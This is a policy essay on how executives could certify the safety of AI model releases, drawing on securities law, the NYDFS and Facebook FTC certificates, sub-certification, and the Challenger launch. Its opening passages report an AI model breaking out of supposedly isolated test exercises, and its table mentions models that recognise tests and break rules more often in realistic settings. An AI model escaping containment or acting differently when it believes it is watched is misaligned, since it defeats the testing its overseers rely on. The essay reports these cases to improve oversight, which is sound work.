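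An executive could also certify that the company followed its safety framework. Like any process certificate, this is weak evidence of safety if the process was poor. An executive who certified in June that staff had completed every planned audit of Mythos 5 could have been telling the truth, even though the audits had missed the model's most worrying behaviour.

An honest executive can also certify something false because the company's search of its records was incomplete. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and disclosed three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident in them, dating from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. An executive who had honestly certified on July 30 that there were only three incidents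 would have been wrong. It would have been safer to certify which records staff had searched and what they had found.

A broader claim is that the remaining risk is below a stated level. In its February *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new chemical or biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. In June, Anthropic (2026) gave Mythos 5 a "very low" rating for alignment risk, the danger that the model itself would act in harmful ways its developer did not intend. After the break-ins came to light, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its report on Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty.

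The June rating was probably sincere, but it lasted only about three months. Neither term has a number attached, so an outsider can't tell how wrong the rating was. A signer who put the chance of a catastrophe at less than 1 in 10,000 a year would give critics a specific claim to challenge, although nobody could measure that chance directly. Limiting the claim to one kind of danger also helps. When Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage, it expressly excluded threats in which deliberate human misuse played a central role.

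The broadest of these claims is that the benefits outweigh the risks. Anthropic said in February that its development and deployment of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because they kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. An executive may sincerely believe this, but the company profits from the release while much of the risk falls on people who never use the model. It is also hard to imagine evidence that would disprove the claim. An executive's signature therefore adds much less to this claim than to a statement about tests or safeguards. A regulator or verification organisation with no stake in the launch would be better placed to judge it.

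### What the public wants to know

One objection to narrow claims is that they don't answer the public's question. A hospital manager who wants to know whether criminals could use a new model against the hospital learns little from a feasibility score of 3 out of 10. A company could sign a dozen true, narrow statements without addressing whether the model is safe. The company also chooses which tests to run, and outsiders may not learn what went wrong. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), Andrew Freedman and Gillian Hadfield, who support the FRONTIER Act, pointed out that the public knew about the summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them.

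If the signer can't know whether a model is safe, certifying it as safe only makes the uncertainty harder to see. A narrow certificate doesn't settle the question either, but it lets an expert notice what is missing. If Anthropic had published a detailed list of its cybersecurity exercises for Mythos 5, someone might have asked why none of them was impossible to solve.

Patients can also rely on narrow certificates they never read, because a regulator has already assessed whether the medicine is worth its risks. Freedman and Hadfield want the FRONTIER Act's verification organisations to make that assessment for AI. Executives could then certify the facts they control, such as which tests staff ran and which safeguards are on.

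This division of work would fail if a company could advertise the broad statement while having its executive sign only the narrow one. "Safe for general use" appeared in a launch announcement, which no officer had to sign. Lawmakers could go beyond SB 53's ban on misleading statements and forbid companies from making stronger safety claims in their advertising than their executives were willing to sign.

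## The wording of a certificate and what its signer claims to know

Even a narrow claim about tests can commit an executive to a great deal or to almost nothing, depending on the wording. Suppose a company's safety framework requires 40 evaluations before a release, and a new model passes all but one, which tests whether its safeguards stop it from helping to attack a hospital's network. If the chief executive certifies that the model passed all 40, the statement is false. If the chief executive adds "to the best of my knowledge", the statement may be true, because it now also depends on what the chief executive knew.

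### From a flat statement to a knowledge qualifier

The firmest wording is a statement of fact, such as "The model passed all 40 evaluations." The test records are enough to disprove it, whatever the signer knew, though the signer's ignorance may affect the punishment. A Qualified Person certifies a batch of medicine in this way.

A signer who writes "After reasonable inquiry, I believe that the model passed all 40 evaluations" is also claiming to have made a reasonable inquiry. The statement is false if they made no such inquiry or did not believe that the model passed. An investigator could use emails, calendars and access logs to show that the signer made no reasonable inquiry, without showing that they knew a test had failed. Not knowing about the failure therefore helps a signer only if they made a reasonable inquiry.

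"To the best of my knowledge and belief" seems to protect a signer who didn't know about the failure, because a prosecutor would normally have to show that the signer knew or believed something different. But an American appeals court has held that similar wording doesn't protect deliberate ignorance. Private insurers in Medicare, the US health programme for older people, have a financial incentive to exaggerate how ill their patients are. They must certify "based on best knowledge, information, and belief" that their data are accurate, complete and truthful. In *USA, et al v. United Healthcare Insurance Co, et al* (2016), the whistleblower James Swoben accused several insurers of designing their reviews of medical records to avoid finding unsupported diagnoses. The court held that an insurer that did this could no longer make the certification. It was ruling on allegations and did not find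 that the insurers had done this.

The weakest of the four common wordings is "based on my knowledge", which Sarbanes-Oxley uses for the section 302 certificate. Read literally, it means only that the signer knows of nothing to the contrary. But in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court held that executives may not sign "without a sufficient basis to believe that the certification is accurate", as JD Supra reported. McLaughlin (2016) said the decision took an expansive view of executives' liability. Even this wording therefore seems to require some grounds for the claim, though it is less clear how much checking the signer must do.

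### The wording and the penalty clause

The penalty clause sets the mental element, the state of mind that a prosecutor or regulator must prove to punish a signer for a false statement. It may be knowledge that the statement was false, recklessness (the signer saw a serious risk that it was false and signed anyway) or negligence (the signer took less care than a reasonable person would). Some laws require no mental element.

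Lawmakers can combine any wording of the certificate with any mental element for the offense. Section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires an unqualified statement but punishes only officers who know it is false. An officer whose staff have deceived them can therefore sign a false certificate without committing a crime.

Letting executives certify "to the best of my knowledge" works badly when the law fines them for negligence. A chief executive who carelessly failed to learn about a failed evaluation could argue that the certificate was true, since it described only what they knew. If the court agreed, there would be no false statement to punish, and the negligence penalty would not apply. The penalty clause is a better place to protect honest signers, because it can distinguish between degrees of fault. For example, it could reserve prison for signers who knew the certificate was false and impose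 a modest fine on those who were careless.

Lawmakers should also specify what state of mind a violation requires. In *Jensen*, the majority did not decide which state of mind the SEC had to prove, although it cited another court's ruling that similar rules did not require an intent to deceive. A concurring judge argued that "not every inaccurate certification is 'false'" and would have required at least recklessness, according to Posner (2016). Fourteen years after Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, the court still had not settled whether an honest but careless officer broke the certification rule.

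A penalty for knowingly certifying something false can sometimes apply to a signer who avoided learning the facts. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, American courts can treat someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A chief executive who tells the head of testing "don't send me that report" could be wilfully blind, but one who was too busy to ask would not be. A prosecutor would probably need an email or a witness to prove that the avoidance was deliberate.

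### Sincere opinions after *Omnicare*

An executive may prefer to certify an opinion, such as "I believe that the remaining risk is acceptable." The leading American case on mistaken opinions concerns a sale of shares by Omnicare, then the largest supplier of medicines to nursing home residents in the United States. Omnicare said it believed it was complying with the law in its registration statement, the document a company files before offering shares to the public. Investors sued, alleging that one of Omnicare's lawyers had warned that a particular contract carried a risk under anti-kickback laws, according to Mondaq's *Context, Reasons, Hedges and Disclaimers*.

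The investors relied on section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which did not require them to prove an intent to deceive (SEC Actions' *Omnicare*). A lower court had ruled that they could sue over the opinion if it turned out to be wrong. The Supreme Court rejected that view in March 2015, holding that a sincere statement of pure opinion is not an untrue statement of fact, even if the opinion later proves wrong. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the ban on false statements was not "an invitation to Monday morning quarterback an issuer's opinions", meaning to judge them with hindsight (ABA Journal's *Misleading corporate statements of opinion can be basis for investor suits*).

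The Court also rejected Omnicare's argument that sincerity was a complete defence. A company can still be liable if it leaves out important facts about what it knew or how it formed its opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would understand from the statement (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council*, 2015). For example, a company that says it believes its contracts are lawful implies that someone competent has looked at them.

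The same approach would work well for an AI certificate. If a chief executive privately thought the risk was too high, the stated opinion would be insincere. If they had never looked at the test results, the opinion would probably mislead readers, who would assume they had. But if they had studied the results and made an honest mistake, they would not be liable. A single worrying result among hundreds of good ones might not make the opinion misleading, since readers expect the evidence to be mixed.

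However, *Omnicare* was a civil case about a law on selling shares. A court might not read the same implied promise into an AI certificate, especially if the executive faced prison. Lawmakers could avoid the doubt by requiring the signer to describe the inquiry behind the opinion, much as SB 1047 would have made officers describe how they had verified compliance.

### New York's choice between certifying and admitting non-compliance

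New York's Department of Financial Services requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to protect their computer systems and to report every year on whether they have done so. Under the original rule, a firm that found any non-compliance could not certify, even if the problem was minor or quickly fixed, according to JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?*. A large bank with thousands of computers was unlikely to go a year without any non-compliance, so its executives had to choose between withholding the certificate and signing one that was probably untrue.

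The department changed this in November 2023. Under NYDFS's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023), a firm must either certify to the department by April 15 that it "materially complied" with the rule during the previous calendar year or acknowledge that it did not. A firm that acknowledges noncompliance must list every section it materially failed to follow, describe the nature and extent of each failure, and either confirm that it has fixed the problems or give a timetable for doing so.

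The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign whichever document the firm submits. An AI law could similarly require signatures from the chief executive, who can stop a release, and the head of safety testing, who knows more about the model.

The certificate of compliance is not limited to what the signer knows. The firm must base it on data and documents "sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate" compliance, and keep them for five years. A bank could therefore break the rule by certifying without adequate records, even if its systems were secure. This makes it hard for executives to benefit from not asking about compliance, because without evidence they have nothing to base the certificate on.

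The word "materially" is the weak point, because a firm that would rather not admit a failure has a reason to call it minor. An executive might argue that the model that failed one of 40 evaluations materially complied because it passed the other 39. An AI law could prevent this by stating that failing any required evaluation is always material.

A law requiring release certificates would also have to specify whether a company could release a model after admitting that the model had failed an evaluation. Yearly reports on computer security do not raise this question, because a New York bank that admits a failure stays open while it fixes the problem. Banning the release would tempt executives to explain the failure away, but if the company could release the model immediately, the admission would have little effect. As a compromise, the law could make the company wait, perhaps for two weeks,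 while the regulator decided whether to intervene.

### Certificates from Facebook's chief executive

In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had broken an earlier privacy order. The settlement also required certificates from Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and from the compliance officers in charge of the company's privacy programme.

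The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) required the signers to certify every quarter, on Facebook's behalf, that its privacy programme complied "in all material respects" with the order and that the company was "not aware of any material noncompliance" that it had not corrected or disclosed to the FTC. It also required a similar certificate once a year covering the whole order.

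The first claim is qualified only by the word "material". The second appears to have a knowledge qualifier, but it refers to what the company knew. If a privacy engineer had found a serious breach and Zuckerberg had not heard about it, the FTC could argue that Facebook knew about it, so the certificate was false. If the order had referred only to Zuckerberg's knowledge, the certificate would have been true.

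The order also limits what signers may rely on. Zuckerberg "shall rely, and be entitled to rely, solely on" his personal knowledge, signed statements from knowledgeable staff, and certain company reports. For the quarterly certificate, those reports are summaries of the quarter's privacy reviews and any material issues in reports of incidents involving users' data. The list protects a chief executive whose staff lie to him, because he is entitled to believe them. It also makes bad news harder for him to avoid, since he has to review the summaries. But it doesn't require him to follow up on a vague or suspicious answer. A list for AI releases should include the full results of any failed evaluation, because staff could leave the failure out of a summary.

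Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), the three commissioners who approved the settlement, wrote in *In re Facebook, Inc* that a false certificate would expose Zuckerberg and the compliance officers to civil and criminal penalties. They also expected the flow of reports to make it harder for him to "claim plausible deniability". The order defines the chief executive as acting "solely in his official capacity", but that should not prevent a prosecution, because the commissioners cited the federal law against false statements to the government, which applies to individuals. That law covers only people who lie knowingly and wilfully, so Zuckerberg would have had little to fear from an honest mistake.

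Like any process certificate, the one for Facebook's privacy programme is only as demanding as the process it covers. Much of the programme requires Facebook to identify risks, choose safeguards and document both, and the company could do all of that and still collect a great deal of personal data.

### The good-faith exception in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would protect honest developers in two ways. When a developer publishes its report on a new model, it may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" any subject the report must cover. The bill would also exempt statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

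The good-faith exception seems to add almost nothing. A developer that knows a statement is inaccurate can hardly be making it in good faith. If it carelessly reports 40 passes instead of 39, it has not acted knowingly, so it does not need the exception. California's SB 53 has a similar exception, but its ban on false statements does not require knowledge, so the exception matters a great deal there. A careless developer may have acted in good faith but not reasonably, in which case the exception would not cover it and it would have to pay. Congress could achieve much the same result by deleting "knowingly".

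Without that word, the main question would be what counts as reasonable. Reasonableness is a sensible standard for a field in which the best available tests still miss some dangers, because a developer that used those tests properly would not be liable for a danger they missed. But a court might judge a developer by what its competitors did, so failing to test for a particular danger could look reasonable if no other company tested for it.

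The bill also treats honest mistakes inconsistently. The largest developers can face a penalty for a material misrepresentation or omission in the summary they send the government after each outside assessment, and that clause doesn't mention knowledge or good faith. The verification organisation's lead partner signs a certificate with no knowledge qualifier, but the bill forbids only knowing misrepresentations by the organisation. A developer could therefore be penalised for an honest mistake in its summary, while the organisation could make the same mistake in the assessment without breaking that ban.

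These rules apply to organisations, and Congress could not simply copy them into an executive's certificate, because the word "knowingly" protects an individual much more than a company. American courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. If the head of testing knew about the failed evaluation, the company might have published a knowingly false report even though the chief executive did not know about it. In a case against the chief executive personally, only the chief executive's own knowledge would count.

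### One claim in five wordings

Suppose three chief executives each had to sign for the model that failed one of its 40 evaluations. The first has read the report on the failure. The second heard from the head of testing that there was "a problem with one of the cyber results", and replied that they didn't need the details. The third asked for all 40 results and received a forged table showing 40 passes. The table below shows how each would fare under five wordings, the last of which is a personal version of the second claim in the Facebook order.

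| Wording | Knew of the failure | Avoided asking | Asked but got a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model passed all 40 evaluations." | Knowingly false | False, but knowingly so only if the signer was wilfully blind | False, but honest |
| "After reasonable inquiry, I believe that the model passed all 40 evaluations." | Knowingly false | False, and probably knowingly so, because the signer knows they did not ask | True |
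| "To the best of my knowledge and belief, the model passed all 40 evaluations." | Knowingly false | Probably false | True |
| "Based on my knowledge, the model passed all 40 evaluations." | Knowingly false | Disputed | True |
| "I am not aware that the model failed any of the 40 evaluations." | Knowingly false | Probably true | True |

The results for the second chief executive are predictions. The third wording is marked "probably false" because the Medicare ruling concerned a very similar phrase. The fourth is marked "disputed" because *Jensen* requires a sufficient basis, and the second chief executive could argue that 39 passes and a competent testing team provided one. Under the last wording, they can truthfully reply that a problem with a result is not necessarily a failure and that they did not know whether this one was.

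All five wordings cover the chief executive who lied, so a law aimed only at liars could use the weakest. The choice of wording matters most for the chief executive who avoided asking. Under the flat statement, a prosecutor who had to prove knowledge would need to show what that executive suspected about the failed test. Under the second wording, the prosecutor could focus on the missing inquiry, because the executive certainly knew that they hadn't made one. The second wording can therefore make carelessness punishable even if the penalty clause covers only knowing falsehoods.

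The chief executive could still reply that trusting an experienced head of testing had seemed reasonable. A more specific statement, such as "I have read the full results of all 40 evaluations", would leave less room for this defence because the signer knows whether it is true.

For the third chief executive, only the flat statement is false. A penalty for knowledge, recklessness or negligence should not apply to them, because they asked for the full results and had no reason to suspect a forgery. But they would still have signed a false statement, and some careful people would refuse to sign anything that a dishonest subordinate could make untrue. However, the flat statement gives the chief executive a reason to have someone compare the table with the original test logs, which might expose the forgery before the release.

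### Wording that nobody can sign and wording that nobody can breach

Honest executives can't sign a certificate that demands too much. No chief executive can truthfully state that a general-purpose model will never contribute to a catastrophe. If the law required that statement, the most careful executives might refuse to sign, and companies would look for others who worried less about the truth. Or everyone might sign, assuming the regulator would not enforce the words literally. Officials could then punish almost any signer after an accident, even one who had been careful.

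If a certificate demands too little, the least informed executive can sign it most easily. A chief executive who has read nothing can truthfully state, "I am not aware of any unacceptable risk." This wording also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep bad news from the signer, which defeats the certificate's purpose.

Lawmakers can use different wording for different parts of the certificate. The signer could make flat statements about their own work, describe the inquiry they made before stating facts learned from other people, and then give a reasoned opinion about risk. For the model in the example, an honest certificate might read: "I have read the full results of all 40 evaluations. The model failed one, on attacks against hospital networks. I believe that the remaining risk is acceptable because the company has disabled the relevant tools, and staff repeated the evaluation on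 March 3 with those tools off." The first chief executive could sign this if it were true, but the second would have to read the results first.

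## Sub-certification beneath the chief executive

A chief executive who signs "I have read the full results of all 40 evaluations" still depends on the people who ran the evaluations and wrote them up. The heads of listed companies have the same problem with their accounts. Most deal with it through sub-certification, in which subordinates sign statements about their own parts of the business before the chief executive and finance chief sign for the whole.

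Sub-certification is standard practice, although the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not require it. EY and the Society for Corporate Governance surveyed 102 companies in late 2025, and 92% collected sub-certifications every quarter, according to EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026). The society's members work in corporate governance, so the practice may be less common at companies that take less interest in governance. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* warns that sub-certification is no substitute for the senior officers' own diligence.

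### Who signs and on what questions

Half of the companies collect between 11 and 30 signatures, and a quarter collect 51 or more. Most signers are senior. Top executives other than the chief executive and finance chief sign at 71% of companies, while ordinary managers sign at only 9%. Half of the companies include "control owners", the employees in charge of a particular check, such as the approval of large payments. Control owners are probably the most useful signers, because a senior vice president may know little more about an individual payment than the chief executive does.

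The most common questions are general. EY found that 85% of companies ask signers to acknowledge that they complied with internal controls, and 82% ask the same about applicable rules. Fewer ask about particular kinds of bad news, such as events after the end of the quarter (58%) or undisclosed problems with customers and suppliers (49%). Signers can easily confirm compliance without thinking, but it is harder to deny a problem with customers when the largest one has just stopped paying.

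About two-thirds of the companies give every signer the same form. *Benchmarking SOX 302 Sub-Certifications* (2018), from the Society for Corporate Governance, reported a share of about 48%, though the two samples may not be comparable. Lawyers have long advised against a single form. Chris Hall of the law firm Perkins Coie told Compliance Week that companies often just have subordinates sign a copy of the chief executive's certificate, when they should add more specific questions. A head of human resources who certifies that the whole report is accurate is vouching for many things he or she has never seen.

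Nobody seems to have published the cost of sub-certification by itself. The average company spent $2.3 million on its whole Sarbanes-Oxley programme in the 2024 financial year, up from $1.6 million two years earlier, according to KPMG figures quoted in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Anastasiades and Fritchie, 2026). Sub-certification is probably a small part of that. If 50 people each spent three hours a quarter on their forms, they would spend 600 hours a year in total, about a third of one full-time employee's hours.

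### How an exception reaches the top

A signer who cannot truthfully agree with part of the form reports an exception. Suppose that a week after the quarter ends, the controller of a company's Brazilian division learns that the division's largest customer has gone bankrupt. The controller writes this on the form, and the head office's accountants check how much the customer owed. If the sum is large, they take the matter to the disclosure committee, the senior staff who decide what the company must tell investors. The committee can have the accounts corrected, add a warning to the report, ask for more evidence or record why no change is needed. The chief executive and finance chief should see the outcome before they sign.

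Many companies have gaps in this chain. EY found that 44% run sub-certification separately from the disclosure committee, while 38% give the committee a formal summary or the detailed answers. About a third have no formal process for examining a concern. Most send the forms after the quarter ends and allow two weeks or less for replies, which leaves little time to investigate any exceptions.

Many of the companies said that staff had rarely or never raised a concern on their forms. This could mean that the accounts were in good order, that staff fixed problems before signing, or that people signed without checking. One respondent said that the forms seldom led to a formal concern but did prompt conversations and changes to the draft report, a benefit that a count of formal concerns would miss.

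### Five areas for a model release

An AI developer could divide the work under a release certificate into five areas, with the head of each signing for it.

| Area | What its head would state | An exception to report |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Staff ran every planned test on the version due for release, with the tools that users will have | Testers had two days instead of two weeks to draw out the model's hacking abilities |
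| Misuse safeguards | The safeguards match those that staff tested, and the signer has listed every known way around them | One wording still gets past the biology filter |
| Alignment tests | Staff ran the planned tests and recorded how often the model seemed to recognise a test | The model broke rules more often in the most realistic setting |
| Security | Only the listed people and systems can copy the model's files | A former contractor's account still works |
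| Monitoring | Monitoring covers customers' use, internal use and testing, and staff respond to its alerts | Monitoring is off for one internal experiment |

Each statement is about work that its signer controls. None of the five heads would have to certify that the model is safe, and the head of security would not have to vouch for the biology tests.

A release committee would do the job of the disclosure committee. If the head of misuse safeguards reported the biology wording, the committee could ask for a fix and a new test, limit who gets access, or recommend that the chief executive accept the risk. The chief executive's certificate should then list the exception and the reason for accepting it. Unlike accountants, who have to wait for the quarter to end, the five heads could start drafting weeks before the launch, while it was still easy to delay.

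### Forty signatures

If each of the five heads collected eight narrower statements from their own staff, the chief executive's certificate would rest on 40 statements. Suppose that each is 98% likely to be correct and that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another no more likely. The chance that all 40 are correct is

0.98^40 ≈ 0.45.

A chief executive who certified without qualification that all 40 sub-certifications were correct would therefore be wrong more often than not, even though every subordinate was quite reliable. For a 95% chance that all 40 are correct, each subordinate would have to be about 99.87% reliable.

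Asking for ten broad statements instead would not solve the problem, because each would have more ways to be wrong. An independent review would help more. If it caught three-quarters of the errors, each statement would be 99.5% reliable, and the chance that all 40 were correct would rise to about 82%.

Most of the errors would probably be harmless, such as a wrong date in a test log. But the arithmetic is a good reason for the chief executive to certify only that he or she collected the statements, read the exceptions and followed them up.

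### One flaw beneath many signatures

The assumption of independence is often false. Suppose all 40 statements rely on the same test environment, a simulated computer network with no connection to the internet, and there is a 2% chance someone set it up wrongly. If that is the only possible source of error, the chance that all 40 statements are correct rises to 98%, but in the other 2% of cases all 40 are wrong.

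The average number of wrong statements is 0.8 whether the errors are independent or come from a shared flaw. If they are independent, five or more statements are wrong only about 0.1% of the time, and an executive can reasonably expect the other signers to expose a bad mistake. A shared flaw makes the 40 signatures no better as evidence than one.

The configuration error behind the break-ins by Anthropic's models was a shared flaw of this kind. The heads of capability testing, alignment testing and security could each have certified in good faith that the exercises were cut off from the internet, and the same error would have made all three certifications false.

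The company could require each signer to list the systems and documents he or she relied on, so that whoever assembles the certificate can see when many signatures depend on the same one. If 30 of 40 signers relied on one network being isolated, that person could ask an engineer who did not build the network to test it. The engineer's signature would be better evidence of isolation than ten more from people who use the network.

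### The readiness certificate for Challenger

NASA had a thorough system of sub-certification when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the booster rockets, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised its work.

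The Presidential Commission that investigated the Challenger accident described four levels of review. Contractors, at Level IV, certified in writing that their parts of the shuttle were ready to fly. NASA's project managers reviewed these certificates at Level III and passed their own endorsements to the programme manager at Level II. The head of space flight at NASA's headquarters chaired the final review, at Level I, about two weeks before the launch. A management team met again the day before launch to deal with any new problems.

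Joseph Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president, signed the company's certificate on January 9. It did not mention the O-rings, although gas had damaged them on earlier flights and NASA knew that their failure could destroy the shuttle. After one case of damage in 1985, NASA had placed a formal constraint on further launches, but Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, had waived it for six flights in a row. The officials at Levels I and II knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. The Presidential Commission found no mention of the problem in "several inches of paper" from the readiness reviews. Everyone had held the required meetings and signed the required forms, but senior officials were relying on paperwork from lower levels that omitted the O-ring problem.

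On the evening of January 27, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch. Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that it should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy challenged the engineers' data.

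Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Boisjoly testified that Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation. Before earlier launches, Thiokol had had to show that the rocket was ready. Lund later explained that this time they had been trying to prove that it would fail, and could not.

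Hardy asked for the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster project, was the company's senior representative at the launch site. According to his notes (McDonald, 1986, in *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*), he told Mulloy that he "would not sign the letter" and that it would have to come from the factory in Utah. Kilminster signed it there and faxed it.

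KPBS's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021) says it was McDonald's job to sign the document, which it describes as an official form. But Mulloy testified that he knew of nobody asking McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster signed all of Thiokol's readiness documents. In any case, McDonald's refusal did not delay the launch, because the company had another signer. A pharmaceutical company with several Qualified Persons can likewise turn to another if one objects.

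McDonald kept arguing for a delay and told the NASA managers he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, then telephoned the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, about the weather at sea, but did not tell him about the dispute over the O-rings. At about 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the matter was settled. When asked why he did not pass the concern on, Lucas said he "was shown a document signed by Mr. Kilminster". The document included no temperature, which McDonald noticed when it came off the fax machine. The launch director later testified he would not have launched if he had known of the engineers' limit.

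On the same morning, another warning was weaker by the time it reached NASA. Rocco Petrone, who ran the Rockwell division that built the shuttle's orbiter, saw pictures of ice on the launch pad and told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA knew it was not safe to launch. One of them, Robert Glaysher, told the meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered him saying that the ice added a small risk that nobody could quantify, and that Rockwell would not give an "unqualified go". NASA's managers felt able to accept that reservation and went ahead with the launch, though the ice did not cause the accident that followed.

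### Changes after the accident

Thiokol demoted McDonald after he told the commission about the engineers' objections. According to KPBS, the company relented when a member of Congress introduced a resolution that threatened its future NASA contracts. It promoted him to vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joint, and shuttle flights resumed in 1988. Few people who refuse to sign can expect similar help from Congress.

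The commission also recommended a safety advisory panel reporting to the shuttle's programme manager. According to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, NASA set one up in January 1987 but had it report to the head of space flight instead, which officials said would make it more independent. Even so, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank and struck it.

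In June 2006, NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might break off. Both signed the readiness certificate but crossed out the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" and wrote their objections by hand. Scolese wrote, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle" (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). They did not appeal the decision to launch, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait for rescue on the International Space Station.

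O'Connor said he voted no partly to make sure the decision went up to NASA's head, Michael Griffin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Griffin approved the launch, and NASA published the certificate with the objections on it. If Discovery had been lost, nobody could have argued that Griffin had not been told. In 1986, by contrast, the only signed document that reached Lucas gave Thiokol's final position and left out the engineers who disagreed.

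### Blame that moves down and warnings that fade

Sub-certification gives many people a reason to check their own work, and it gives a worried engineer a form for recording concerns. It also gives a chief executive more people to blame. HealthSouth's founder blamed his finance chiefs, and sub-certificates would have made that defence easier. FindLaw warns of companies in which "no one knows where" responsibility stops. A junior employee who knows that the boss has signed something false may also feel that reporting it is now someone else's job.

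A law could deal with this by stating that sub-certificates support the chief executive's own inquiry but do not replace it. The chief executive would have to follow up every serious exception and would be responsible for the subordinates' budget and deadlines. Subordinates should be liable only for knowingly false statements about their own work. The law should also protect them from punishment for reporting an exception or refusing to sign, and require the company to record each refusal so that it could not quietly find another signer.

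Warnings weaken on the way up for more ordinary reasons. Each manager shortens the message, leaves out what seems settled and prefers not to alarm the next person up. At TSB, a supplier's hedged letter reached the board as one executive's assurance that the bank could rely on it. The best remedy is to send the signer's original words all the way up. Managers could add comments but not edit the text.

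The release committee should also ask each signer for a plain yes or no. If the head of alignment testing says nothing, the committee should count that as a no. Near the end of the 1986 telephone conference, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with Thiokol's new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that nobody had asked for his view on the final decision.

If every exception went to the chief executive in full, the serious ones could get lost among dozens of wrong dates and late forms. The committee could settle the minor ones and give the chief executive a one-line list of them. But any signer who votes no should be able to send the objection straight to the chief executive, as O'Connor did with Griffin, even if everyone else on the committee thinks the problem is solved.

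## How indemnities, insurance and clawbacks change what the signer can lose

A chief executive who signs a false certificate over a subordinate's objection may lose very little, even if a court imposes a large penalty. The company can often pay the penalty on the executive's behalf (indemnification). Most large companies also buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which covers claims against individuals for their work at the company. The maximum penalty in a statute is therefore a poor guide to what an executive would personally pay.

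Suppose a chief executive certifies that a new model passed all 40 required evaluations, although it failed one. A regulator finds out and sues the executive for $20 million. The company is incorporated in Delaware, as most large American companies are.

### What the company can pay

The first expense is legal fees. Section 145 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets the company pay an officer's legal costs as the case goes on, even in a criminal trial. The officer must promise to repay the money if they turn out not to be entitled to it. The law does not require security for that promise, so the company may never recover the money from someone who has just lost both a lawsuit and a job. If the officer wins, the company must cover the reasonable costs of the defence.

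The company can pay a judgment, fine or settlement for the chief executive only if the executive acted in good faith and reasonably believed that their conduct was not opposed to the company's interests. In a criminal case, the executive must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful.

A chief executive who knew about the failed evaluation should fail this test, while one who relied on a forged table of results should pass it easily. An executive who avoided asking is a harder case, because they could argue that they trusted an experienced head of testing and that an early launch was good for the company. Since the test is about the company's interests, an executive whose release was careless towards the public might still pass. Lawmakers might add a fine for negligence to make executives ask more questions, but the company could often pay it for them.

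The people who apply the test may also sympathize with the chief executive. If the chief executive still works at the company, the decision falls to directors who are not parties to the case, a committee of those directors, independent lawyers or the shareholders. Some of the directors may have supported the launch. Under the statute, a settlement or even a conviction does not by itself create a presumption of bad faith.

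The rules are stricter when the company sues its own officer, or when shareholders sue on its behalf. The company can then pay the officer's legal costs but not the judgment, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains. Otherwise the officer would pay damages to the company and the company would give the money back.

### What an insurer can pay

Delaware lets a company insure its officers even against liabilities that the company itself is not legally allowed to pay. This directors and officers (D&O) insurance matters most when the company is bankrupt, or when the officer owes money to the company. Every policy has a limit, and defence costs usually count towards it, so a long case can use up much of the cover before anyone pays a judgment.

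Directors' and officers' (D&O) policies normally exclude fraud, but the exclusion takes effect late. Delaware requires D&O policies from captive insurers, which a business sets up to insure its own risks, to exclude deliberate crimes, deliberate fraud and knowing violations of the law. The exclusion applies only after a final judgment in the underlying case has established the misconduct and no appeal remains. A ruling in a separate dispute between the insurer and the officer does not count. Commercial policies often use similar wording.

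Insurance can pay for the defence of a chief executive who lied until the last appeal. If the executive settles first, the policy's exclusion for dishonesty may never apply, because it depends on a final judgment. This gives a guilty executive a strong reason to settle, and the insurer may pay the settlement without the regulator knowing. Many policies also exclude fines, so a settlement may be easier to insure if it calls the payment "damages".

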